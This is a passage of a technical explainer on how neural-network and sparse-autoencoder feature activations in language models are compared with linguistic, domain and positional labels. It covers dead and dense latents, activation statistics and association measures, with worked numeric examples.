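# Feature activations in language models: how they vary with linguistic category, domain and position, and what that shows

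## What is a feature activation, and what is it compared with?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. To make each prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers, and its code doesn't specify what any of them represents. One way to find out is to run a large body of text through the model, record the value of a single unit in the network at every point, and compare those values with known facts about the text, such as which words are nouns, which passages are in French, which come from legal documents, and where each sentence begins.

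Here, a *feature* is a unit inside the network, and its *activation* is the value it takes at one point in a text. A *property* is a labelled characteristic of the text, such as being a noun. Many papers use "feature" for both. This is convenient but a bit dangerous, because the shared word implies that the unit matches the characteristic, which is what the comparison should test.

### From text to vectors

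Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into *tokens*. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is split into several. Capitalization and a leading space also change the token, so a common word such as "on" often has four versions: "on", "On", " on" and " On" (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, 2024).

The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, this vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running total is the *residual stream*, an idea that course notes from the Bau Lab credit to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In the notation of *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), a set of reading notes on that work,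 the first steps are

$$x_0 = W_E t, \qquad x_1 = x_0 + \sum_h h(x_0), \qquad x_2 = x_1 + m(x_1).$$

Here $t$ is the token and $W_E$ is the matrix that converts it to a vector. Each $h$ is an attention head, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m$ is a feed-forward layer, which works on one token's vector at a time. This pattern repeats layer by layer until a final matrix converts the total into a score for every possible next token. In these left-to-right models, the vector at "cat" depends only on "cat" and the tokens before it.

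A *neuron* is one unit of a feed-forward layer. Its activation is

$$a_j = \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

a weighted sum of the numbers in the incoming vector, plus a constant, passed through a simple curve $\sigma$. The neuron then adds its own fixed output vector to the residual stream, scaled by $a_j$. In GPT-2, the 2019 model family that Gurnee and colleagues studied in replication, the curve flattens out close to zero for negative inputs and rises for positive ones, and they count a neuron as active when its value is above zero. One of their medium-sized models has 98,304 neurons.

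### From neurons to latents

Researchers were matching units to properties before the transformer existed. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained recurrent networks, which carry a running state from one character to the next, on *War and Peace* and on the source code of Linux. One cell started each line at a high value and decayed with every character until the newline, so it tracked position in the line. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or grew stronger as code became more deeply indented. Training passed error signals back over at most 100 characters, yet the quotation cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230. Karpathy and colleagues presented these cells as passages of text coloured by activation, which shows that such cells exist but not how often they misfire.

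Two years later Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, put a figure on one match. Their recurrent network had 4,096 units and learned to predict the next byte in more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. When they fitted a classifier to its units, one unit stood out. A threshold on that unit's value alone sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096. When they held the unit at a fixed positive or negative value, the tone of the reviews that the network generated changed to match. The label in this case belonged to the whole review, so the accuracy figure concerns the unit's value after the last byte and leaves its behaviour at each word along the way unmeasured. (They did plot that behaviour for six reviews.)

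Despite results like these, the single neuron is mostly not a natural unit to study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small transformer that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more distinct things than it has neurons by giving each one its own combination of neurons, so that every neuron belongs to several combinations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same hypothesis.

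Crowding may not be necessary for neurons to mix contexts. Bricken and colleagues consider one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of context, A to D, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the prediction is perfect a quarter of the time and otherwise a blind guess among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the prediction is always a guess between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training favors the mixed neuron because its loss is lower. This toy example gives a reason why a network with plenty of room might still end up with neurons that no single label fits.

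Hence the move, from 2023 on, to a different unit. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the vectors inside the first. It has an encoder and a decoder, which Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, write as

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

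The encoder turns the model's vector $x$ into a much longer vector $f$. Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one *latent*. The decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ by adding up one fixed vector per latent, its *decoder direction*, scaled by that latent's activation. In the basic version, which Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, set out, training minimises

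$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert f \rVert_1 ,$$

where the first term punishes a bad reconstruction and the second punishes activation of any sort, so that most latents sit at zero on most tokens. A larger $\alpha$ buys more zeros at the price of a worse reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons and concentrated on an SAE with 4,096 latents. Sun and colleagues work with SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Nothing in the loss mentions nouns, French or sentiment, and whether the latents line up with such properties is something to check afterwards.

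### One activation on one sentence

In this example with invented values, each word of the sentence "I saw the cute cat" is one token, and the model's vectors have only three numbers. Latent A has encoder weights $(0.5, -1, 2)$ and a constant of $-1.5$, and $\sigma$ replaces negative results with zero. At "cat", the residual stream is $(2, 0.5, 1.6)$, so the weighted sum is $1 - 0.5 + 3.2 = 3.7$, and adding the constant gives an activation of 2.2. At "the", the residual stream is $(1, 1.2, 0.3)$, so the weighted sum is $0.5 - 1.2 + 0.6 = -0.1$. Adding the constant gives $-1.6$, which $\sigma$ replaces with zero. If the decoder direction of A is $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$, the latent contributes $(1.32, 0, 1.76)$ to the reconstruction at "cat" and nothing at "the".

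A real case differs mainly in size. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) use an SAE with 131,072 latents to encode vectors of 4,096 numbers from Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta.

The meaning of a zero depends on the function $\sigma$. In the example above, a zero means the sum was negative. Some SAEs have a learned threshold for each latent, so a small positive sum can also give a zero. Others, known as TopK, keep only the $k$ largest values on each token, so a latent can be zero just because others were larger. Researchers sometimes avoid this ambiguity. For example, when Sun and colleagues looked for latents that track position, they recorded how far the residual stream pointed along each decoder direction, whether or not the latent passed its threshold.

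### The table

Repeat the calculation for every token and every latent, add what is known about each token, and the result is a table. Here is a tiny one, again with invented activations, for the English sentence and a French one:

| Token | Latent A | Latent B | Part of speech | Language | Domain | Position | Preceding token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0 | 5.1 | pronoun | English | fiction | 1 | none |
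| saw | 0 | 0 | verb | English | fiction | 2 | I |
| the | 0 | 0 | determiner | English | fiction | 3 | saw |
| cute | 0.4 | 0 | adjective | English | fiction | 4 | the |
| cat | 2.2 | 0 | noun | English | fiction | 5 | cute |
| Le | 0 | 4.8 | determiner | French | encyclopedia | 1 | none |
| chat | 1.9 | 0 | noun | French | encyclopedia | 2 | Le |
| dort | 0 | 0 | verb | French | encyclopedia | 3 | chat |

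The position column suggests that latent B fires on whatever comes first, though someone who saw only the English rows and the part-of-speech column would take it for a pronoun detector. Bondielli and colleagues report an example with real latents. When they put "1." in front of template sentences such as "I saw the cute cat", the latents that had fired on the opening "I" fired on the number instead. A worse problem with the toy table is that all its French is encyclopedia text and all its English is fiction, so it cannot separate language from domain, even with more columns.

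The treebank that Bondielli and colleagues used has 252,284 tokens, and 130,246 of the latents fired at least once on it, so the table has about 33 billion cells. The other 826 latents never fired, so we can't tell from this corpus what they respond to. Gurnee and colleagues ran 100 million tokens, which would give nearly ten trillion cells for one medium-sized model. At that size, it makes sense to keep running totals instead of the table itself.

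Shu and colleagues describe the standard method, which collects the texts that activate a latent most strongly and summarises what they share. This is quick and often suggests a good first guess, but it ignores weaker activations, which may follow another pattern. It also ignores every noun on which a supposed noun latent didn't activate. Bondielli and colleagues argue for checking latents against a full inventory of categories for this sort of reason.

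### Where the labels come from

The most careful labels come from a *treebank*, a corpus whose words carry grammatical annotations. Bondielli and colleagues used GUM, an English treebank that covers academic writing, blogs, legal text, news and other genres, and marks each word with one of 17 parts of speech. When the tokenizer split a word into several tokens, they kept only the activations on the first, reasoning that the word's identity first becomes available there and that averaging over the tokens might dilute the signal. But the model has not yet processed the rest of the word at that point, so the label describes the whole word while the activation is computed from a fragment. Even when a word is not split, its label can depend on later words that the model has not yet processed. In "the light bag", an annotator who has read to the end marks "light" as an adjective, but the activation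 at "light" would be exactly the same if the text had continued "the light flickered".

Domain labels usually come from corpus metadata. Gurnee and colleagues took theirs from the Pile, a large training corpus that records which sub-collection each document belongs to. Such labels require no extra annotation, but they are coarse, since every document in a collection of medical abstracts gets the same label.

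A corpus of 100 million tokens is too large to label by hand for part of speech. Gurnee and colleagues instead built several hundred automatic tests using spaCy, a software package that predicts part of speech, grammatical role and word form, and simple rules about the token itself, such as whether it contains a digit. They also shifted the labels by one place, so that each token carried the label of the token before it, and found many neurons that respond to the previous token. Where an automatic tagger makes mistakes, a feature that responds correctly will look unreliable.

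In principle, measuring position requires only counting. Sun and colleagues measured distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph by counting from the last full stop or newline, but these are only proxies for the actual boundaries. A full stop also ends "Dr.", and the latents that tracked paragraphs in their study did not respond to newlines that the researchers had inserted artificially.

A language model can annotate properties that no tagger or metadata covers. Sun and colleagues used one to describe what certain latents responded to, and then as a judge. They steered Gemma 2 2B towards one of two opposed latents while it generated text, and used the judge to decide which latent's example texts the output resembled more. When the examples came from the same context, the judge returned "unclear" in about 2% to 5% of cases for the pairs they list. With examples from other contexts,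 it did so in 53% to 80% of cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that these latents attach to different ideas in different texts, and they may well be right. But the annotator's answer depended heavily on which examples it received, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use such answers as labels.

With all of these sources, a table can show a match only with a property that someone thought to label. Gurnee and colleagues concede that their topic labels left many interpretable neurons uncategorised.

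### Two questions to ask of it

Once the table exists, a researcher can start from the property or from the feature. Starting from the property means taking all the nouns and asking how the feature behaves on them: how often it fires, and how strongly. Starting from the feature means taking all the tokens on which it fires and asking what share are nouns. In the toy table, latent A fires on both nouns, so the first answer is two out of two. It also fires on "cute", so the second is two out of three. (These two shares are *recall* and *precision*.)

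The two answers can differ much more than that. Gurnee and colleagues found that the most common interpretable type of neuron fires almost exactly when the token is one particular word. When such a neuron for the word "on" fires, the token is very probably a preposition. But the neuron doesn't fire on most prepositions, because they are usually other words, such as "of", "in" and "to". Calling it a preposition neuron would correctly describe the tokens it fires on, but would wrongly suggest that it usually fires on prepositions. Conversely, a latent that fires on nearly every token will fire on nearly every noun, but its firing is almost no help in telling whether a token is a noun.

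Bondielli and colleagues measure the share of tokens with a given tag on which at least one of a chosen group of latents fires. They also train classifiers to predict the tag from the latents. How well a latent predicts a tag depends on the corpus as well as on the latent. Nouns make up about one in six tokens in the treebank text used for the reported classifier results. In a corpus with a smaller proportion of nouns, nouns would make up a smaller share of a latent's firings, even if the latent fired on nouns and on other words at the same rates.

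## What does the distribution of a feature's activations show?

Each feature in the table has a column of activations, one for each token. Even without any labels, the distribution of these activations can rule out some descriptions of the feature. For example, a feature that fires on 40% of all tokens can't be a reliable detector for the word "on", even if its strongest examples all contain that word.

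### Frequency, skew and kurtosis

The simplest statistic is *activation frequency*, the share of tokens on which the activation is above zero or above a stated threshold. In the toy table, latent A fires on three of eight tokens, with values of 0.4, 2.2 and 1.9, so its frequency is 37.5%. With a threshold of 1, "cute" (0.4) no longer counts and the frequency is 25%. Published frequencies are comparable only if they use the same threshold.

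Frequency doesn't measure how strongly a feature fires, so researchers also plot a histogram of the non-zero values. They leave out the zeros because, for a feature that fires on 1% of tokens, the zeros would form a bar 99 times as large as all the others combined. The mean over all tokens mixes frequency and strength. A feature that fires on 2% of tokens with an average value of 3 has the same mean, 0.06, as one that fires on 60% of tokens with an average value of 0.1.

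Two further numbers describe the shape. For activations $a_1, \dots, a_N$ with mean $\bar a$ and standard deviation $s$,

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(\frac{a_i - \bar a}{s}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(\frac{a_i - \bar a}{s}\right)^4 .$$

Cubing keeps the sign, so skew is positive when the long tail is on the high side. The fourth power gives most of the weight to values far from the mean, so kurtosis is large when a few tokens have extreme values. A Gaussian (the bell curve) has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, though some software subtracts the 3. Running totals of $a$, $a^2$, $a^3$ and $a^4$ are enough to compute skew and kurtosis.

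Suppose a feature has the value 10 on one token in a hundred and zero on the rest. Its mean is 0.1 and its standard deviation is about 0.995, so each high value is about 9.95 standard deviations above the mean. The skew is then about $0.01 \times 9.95^3 \approx 9.9$ and the kurtosis about $0.01 \times 9.95^4 \approx 98$. If the feature fires on one token in a thousand instead, the skew rises to about 32 and the kurtosis to about 998. Replacing the 10 with a 50 changes neither, so for a feature that is either off or on at a fixed value, skew and kurtosis measure only how often it fires.

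Skew and kurtosis add more information when values are graded. For example, a neuron's weighted sum, before the activation function $\sigma$, might follow a Gaussian with a mean two standard deviations below zero. The sum is above zero on only 2.3% of tokens, so the neuron might look selective from its frequency alone. But the sum has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, so the neuron's firings are the upper end of one continuous distribution, with nothing separating them from the other tokens. This test only works on the values before $\sigma$, because a Gaussian centred on zero has a skew of 1.6 once $\sigma$ has replaced its negative values with zeros.

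### Neurons that recur across models

In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues compared these statistics between neurons that recur in separately trained models and neurons that don't. They used five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. A neuron with a counterpart in all five is less likely to be an accident of one training run, and they expected such neurons to be easier to interpret.

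Gurnee and colleagues correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in each of four other models over 100 million tokens, and kept the best match from each. They averaged the four best correlations, subtracted the score of a randomly rotated baseline, and counted a neuron as universal if more than 0.5 remained. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or 1.27% (they report 1.23%). The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a small model from another family, and 4.16% in the small GPT-2. They acknowledge that there is no principled threshold, so the "1% to 5%" in their summary depends on the choice of 0.5.

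Before $\sigma$ is applied, the universal neurons' values were usually negative and occasionally very positive, which gave them high skew, high kurtosis and a lower activation frequency than other neurons in the same layer. The other neurons usually had a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3. Universal neurons differ partly because they tend to have a large negative constant $b_j$, which keeps the sum below zero unless something in the incoming vector outweighs it. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a neuron that responds to just one thing should have this kind of distribution.

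However, some of the association between high kurtosis and universality may come from how universality is measured. Suppose two neurons both jump by 10 on the same 1% of tokens, and otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. The shared jumps contribute 0.99 to each neuron's variance and the independent part contributes 0.25, so the correlation is $0.99/1.24 \approx 0.8$. These neurons would easily count as universal, even though they have nothing in common on 99% of tokens. Two near-Gaussian neurons can only reach 0.8 by agreeing across the whole range of text. High kurtosis therefore makes it easier for a neuron to count as universal, so the two are not independent signs that a neuron is interpretable.

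### Features that never fire

Some features never activate, so their columns contain only zeros. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) recorded the activations of feed-forward neurons in OPT, a family of open models from Meta, at sizes from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In OPT, $\sigma$ turns every negative sum into exactly zero, so no threshold is needed to decide whether a neuron fired. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons never fired throughout a sample of more than 20 million tokens.

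These "dead" neurons were common only in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. In the layers with the most dead neurons, the remaining neurons also fired least often. Voita and colleagues offer a possible explanation that fits these results. They suggest that early layers deal with a limited set of shallow patterns, such as particular words, so a large model has enough neurons to dedicate some to single patterns. Later layers would deal with far more meanings than they have neurons, so each neuron would have to represent several.

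They also concede that a neuron with no recorded firings might respond to something too rare to appear in their data. We can work out how rare. If a neuron fires on a share $q$ of tokens, the chance that it stays silent through $N$ independent tokens is

$$(1-q)^N \approx e^{-qN},$$

which drops to 5% when $qN$ is about 3. Silence over 20 million tokens is therefore good evidence against any frequency above about one in 6.7 million, and says little about lower ones. For the 826 latents that never fired on the treebank used by Bondielli and colleagues, the same calculation gives a limit of only one in 84,000.

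Tokens in real text are also far from independent. A neuron for chess notation might fire hundreds of times in one document and never in the next ten thousand, so the variety of the text matters as much as the amount. Presumably for this reason, Voita and colleagues added parliamentary proceedings, legal texts, medical abstracts and question-and-answer pages for this part of their study.

A latent can also be dead for a reason that has nothing to do with the text. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on many kinds of model. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. They traced the difference to entries in the model's vectors that have a large and nearly constant value on every input. If $\mu$ is the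 average vector, a latent's weighted sum splits into two parts:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu).$$

The part $w \cdot \mu$ is the same for every input. In their illustration, one entry is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. If a latent's initial weight on the large entry is $-0.01$, that entry contributes $-10$ to every sum, and ordinary variation in the other entries can't raise the sum above zero. If the weight is $+0.01$, the entry contributes $+10$ and the latent fires on every input.

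Simon and colleagues measure the severity of this problem as $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert s\rVert$, where $s$ now lists the standard deviation of each entry. Before training begins, the expected share of latents whose sum is never positive is

$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard Gaussian below a value, and $C$ depends only on the number of inputs checked. For 100,000 inputs, $C$ is about 4.26. Almost no latents are dead at $\gamma = 1$, but 20% are at $\gamma = 5$ and 39% at $\gamma = 15$, which is roughly the value for AlphaFold3. The share can't rise above half. For 10 million inputs, $C$ is about 5.2, and the share at $\gamma = 5$ falls to 15%. So a quarter of the latents that looked dead in the smaller sample do activate, but rarely.

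In a TopK SAE, a latent can also be dead because it never ranks among the $k$ largest, even if its sum is sometimes positive. With $k = 64$ and 8,192 latents, the share of dead latents approaches 99.2% as $\gamma$ grows. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial share of dead latents was 0.82 for latents whose sum was never positive and 0.89 for latents that never ranked among the $k$ largest.

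Training revives many dead latents, but slowly when $\gamma$ is high. On artificial data with $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% were still dead after two million steps. Subtracting the average vector before training works much better, and on AlphaFold3 it cut the initial dead share from 98% to under 5%. At the layers chosen to represent each model, it removed nearly all the initial deaths in every model except Evo1, a genomic model whose vectors vary in only a few directions.

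For every language model in their collection, Simon and colleagues could train an SAE with no dead latents. They found that a high learning rate or a strong sparsity penalty can kill latents during training. Anyone who finds many dead latents in a language model's SAE should probably check those settings before drawing conclusions about the text.

### Features that fire on a large share of tokens

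The offset that keeps some latents from firing makes others fire on every input. So a latent that fires very often might also be an artifact of the SAE, and researchers have disagreed about whether most such latents are. They are usually called *dense* latents and defined as those with an activation frequency above 10%. They conflict with the SAE's aim of having only a few latents active at once, and the texts on which they fire often seem to have nothing in common.

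*Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a 2025 post by Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith, describes a change to the training penalty that discourages dense latents. One commenter objected that a dense latent might be part of something the model represents on most tokens. Splitting it into rarer latents could then raise interpretability scores while making the SAE a worse description of the model. The objection is reasonable, and activation frequencies alone can't show whether it is correct.

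Dense latents are few, but they account for a lot of activity. Counts from Sun and colleagues imply that an SAE with roughly 16,000 latents has about 105 dense ones at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. Suppose that 100 latents each fire on 30% of tokens and 16,000 others each fire on 0.3%. An average token then has 30 dense latents active and 48 others, so under 1% of the latents produce 38% of the firings. In research notes from Google DeepMind (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that dense latents barely affect the average interpretability rating of a random sample of latents, however hard they are to interpret. They explore weighting each latent by how often it fires instead.

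Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the residual stream. They trained an SAE at layer 25, then deleted from the model's vectors the subspace that its dense latents span, meaning all the directions that combinations of those latents can produce. They trained a new SAE on what remained and counted the dense latents again. As a control, they did the same with the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the comparison with SAEs of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

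The new SAE had very few dense latents, while the control still had many. If the training procedure alone produced dense latents, the new SAE should have learned a new set. In a separate check, the number of dense latents stabilized within about the first 100,000 training steps and did not fall with longer training.

This is good evidence that dense latents depend on something in the residual stream, but it does not show that the model uses that part of the stream. A large constant offset, of the kind Simon and colleagues describe, is also in the residual stream, and deleting it would also remove the latents it had activated. The control matched the number of latents removed, but the dense latents may well account for far more of the vectors' total variation than the same number of rare ones. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of rarer signals, and say they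 have explained fewer than half of the dense latents.

Some of the dense latents the researchers could explain track position. At layer 25, about 40% lay partly in directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts next, and another 20% raised or lowered the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. The researchers found both groups by examining weights, because it is hard to tell what such latents do from the texts on which they fire.

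Many dense latents also come in opposite pairs. Sun and colleagues give each latent $i$ an antipodality score,

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \text{sim}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}, W_{\text{enc}}^{(j)}\big)\cdot \text{sim}\big(W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}, W_{\text{dec}}^{(j)}\big),$$

where $W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}$ are the latent's encoder weights and decoder direction, and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and $-1$ for opposite ones. A latent whose partner has similarities of $-0.98$ and $-0.96$ scores 0.94. Two near-copies would also score highly, because both similarities would be positive, but they checked for such copies and found none. Most latents with a frequency above 30% scored over 0.9.

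This is probably because latent activations can't be negative. If some quantity in the residual stream runs from $-3$ to $+3$, the SAE needs one latent for the positive half and another for the negative half. When the quantity is spread evenly around zero, each latent can fire on nearly half of all tokens. Each latent's histogram is then lopsided, even though the quantity itself is symmetric. Subtracting the negative latent's activation from the positive latent's recovers the quantity, so it makes sense to put the difference in the table as a single column.

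*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, reports that the two members of a pair never activate together, and that SAEs trained from different random seeds find the same dense subspace but divide it into different latents. This is a problem for anyone who correlates a single dense latent with a property, because a second SAE trained on the same model might not contain that latent.

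Some neurons also activate very often. Gurnee and colleagues found that nearly all of these neurons have output vectors that point almost opposite to their input weights. When such a neuron fires, it reduces the part of the residual stream that made it fire. These neurons are mostly in the first quarter of the network and don't recur across random seeds. Gurnee and colleagues list them among the results they don't fully understand.

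### What the strongest examples leave out

Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the examples that activate it most strongly, but these cover very little of its activation distribution. A latent that fires on 1% of 100 million tokens fires a million times, so its top 20 examples are the strongest 0.002% of its firings.

*Quantile sampling* is a way around this. Researchers sort a latent's non-zero activations, cut the sorted list into bands with equal numbers of firings, and read the same number of examples from each band. Bands of equal width would work less well, because most firings are usually weak and would land in the lowest band. Here are invented results for a latent that someone has labelled "French" after reading its strongest examples:

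| Band of firings | Mean activation | Share in French text |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest fifth | 8.0 | 90% |
| Second fifth | 3.0 | 60% |
| Middle fifth | 1.5 | 35% |
| Fourth fifth | 0.8 | 20% |
| Weakest fifth | 0.3 | 10% |

Only 43% of this latent's firings are in French text, though its strongest examples might all be French. Weighted by activation, the French share is 71%, which may be the better measure because a firing at 0.3 adds much less to the reconstruction than a firing at 8. Smith and colleagues remark that small activations don't seem interpretable. One could treat them as noise and raise the threshold, but the claim then becomes "strong activations of this latent indicate French", and it should be reported with the threshold and the share of firings discarded.

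The lower bands might also hold something other than noise. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) argue that different ranges of a neuron's values can track different concepts. They use "neuron" to mean one entry in a layer's output vector, and their labels apply to whole texts, such as the topic of a news story. In Llama-3.2-3B, they took neurons that respond strongly to a topic and read news stories from the bottom, middle and top of each neuron's range for that topic.

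One neuron activated mainly on stories about science and technology. Stories near the middle of its activation range were about microprocessors, and those near the top mixed technology with business, such as subscription plans for wireless internet. Near the bottom were a story about genes and marathon running and another about soldiers voting by e-mail. A second neuron's stories were about business in the middle of its range and shifted towards technology at the top, so someone who read only its highest examples could easily have misidentified its topic. These few stories were chosen from two neurons, so they show that such shifts occur but not how common they are.

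Haider and colleagues studied many more neurons. Within a single class of text, the average skew was close to 0 and the average kurtosis was between 3.2 and 4.0, depending on the dataset. The average skew is weak evidence of normality, because positive and negative skews cancel. The researchers also measured the largest gap between each neuron's cumulative distribution and a Gaussian's, and counted a neuron as practically normal if the gap was below 0.1. Over 99% of neurons met this criterion on four of the five datasets, and 91% did on the other. But the criterion can miss heavy tails. A neuron whose activation jumped by five standard deviations on 1% of texts would have a gap of about 0.03, so it would count as practically normal despite a kurtosis of 6.7.

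Haider and colleagues assign each class a range of a neuron's values from $m - \tau s$ to $m + \tau s$, where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's values for that class and $\tau$ sets the width. With $\tau = 1$ and Gaussian values, the range contains 68% of the class's values. It also contains 16% of the values of a second class with the same spread if the means are two standard deviations apart, and 48% if they are one standard deviation apart. The method therefore depends on how well the classes separate. Classes separated best in the neurons with the highest values for a class, and overlapped heavily in the lowest-ranked neurons and in the early layers of GPT-2.

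Altering a neuron only while its value was inside the range did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts than masking the neuron completely. On the Llama model, the difference was up to 14 points. Some of the reduction must come from altering the neuron on fewer texts.

The unlabelled histogram may show none of these ranges. If two equally common classes have Gaussian activations with the same standard deviation, and their means are two standard deviations apart, the combined histogram has a single hump, with a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 2.5. It looks much like one Gaussian, and the two classes can't be distinguished without the labels.

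## How is the link between a feature and a category measured?

For a feature that either fires or doesn't, and a property that a token either has or lacks, the whole comparison comes down to four counts. Take an invented corpus of 1,000,000 tokens, 10,000 of them Arabic, and a feature that fires on 9,000 of the Arabic tokens and on 9,900 others:

| | Arabic | Not Arabic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
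| Fires | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 |
| Silent | 1,000 | 980,100 | 981,100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Researchers have many ways of boiling this table down to one number, and the numbers give very different impressions of the same feature.

### Measures that use only the counts

*Recall* and *precision* are the two shares worked out for the toy table, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of non-Arabic tokens on which the feature fires:

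$$\text{recall} = \frac{9{,}000}{10{,}000} = 0.90, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{9{,}900}{990{,}000} = 0.01, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{9{,}000}{18{,}900} \approx 0.48 .$$

So the feature catches nine Arabic tokens in ten and rarely fires on anything else, yet more than half of its firings are on other text. *F1* combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into a score that is high only if both are high:

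$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} \approx 0.62 .$$

F1 sensibly leaves out the 980,100 tokens that are not Arabic and on which the feature does not fire, because they would dominate the score. Plain accuracy, the share of all tokens on which the feature and the label match, includes them and is 98.9% here, but a feature that never fired would score 99.0%.

As the neuron for "on" showed, a label can have high precision and still be too broad. With high recall, it can still be too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) illustrates both problems with a neuron that activates only on pets. Suppose a corpus mentions 1,000 animals, of which 400 are pets and 250 of those are dogs, and the neuron fires on all 400 pets. The label "animal" then has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4, while "dog" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.63. (The paper uses the two names the other way round, because it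 treats the neuron as the truth and the label as a guess about it. Both conventions are in use, so it pays to check before comparing published figures.)

The *ratio of activation frequencies* is recall divided by the false-positive rate. Here it is $0.90/0.01 = 90$, which means the feature fires 90 times as often on Arabic as on other text. The ratio alone can make a nearly useless feature look good. A feature that fired on ten Arabic tokens and nothing else would have an infinite ratio but a recall of 0.001.

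*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing whether the feature fired reduces uncertainty about the label. Uncertainty here means entropy, $H = -\sum p \ln p$, in units called nats:

$$I(\text{label}; \text{firing}) = H(\text{label}) - H(\text{label} \mid \text{firing}).$$

Without the feature, the label's entropy is only 0.056 nats, because "not Arabic" is nearly always the right guess. The entropy is 0.692 when the feature fires, almost that of a coin toss, and 0.0080 when it doesn't. The feature fires on 1.89% of tokens, so the average remaining entropy is $0.0189 \times 0.692 + 0.9811 \times 0.0080 \approx 0.021$. The mutual information is the reduction from 0.056 to 0.021, about 0.035 nats, or 63% of the label's entropy. Dividing by the label's entropy makes rare and common properties comparable.

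Mutual information also works for properties with many values, such as 17 parts of speech or position in the text. It scores a feature that is reliably inactive on Arabic as highly as one that is reliably active on it, whereas precision alone would not detect the inactive one.

### Measures that use the strength of activation

*ROC-AUC* is the chance that a randomly chosen Arabic token has a higher activation than a randomly chosen other token, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for a useless feature and 1 for a perfect one. The name comes from the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. If every firing in the example has the same strength, the Arabic token has the higher activation with probability $0.90 \times 0.99 = 0.891$ and the two tie with probability 0.108, so ROC-AUC is $0.891 + 0.108/2 = 0.945$.

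*Cohen's d* is the distance between two average activations, in units of the typical spread within each group. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used it to find latents that respond more to reasoning text than to other text. In their notation,

$$d = \frac{\bar a^{R} - \bar a^{NR}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad s_{\text{pooled}}^2 = \frac{(n_R-1)s_R^2 + (n_{NR}-1)s_{NR}^2}{n_R+n_{NR}-2},$$

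where $R$ and $NR$ mark reasoning and non-reasoning text, $n$ is the number of samples, and $s$ is the standard deviation. For the Arabic feature, if every firing has an activation of 1, the averages are 0.90 and 0.01, the pooled standard deviation is 0.103, and $d$ is 8.6.

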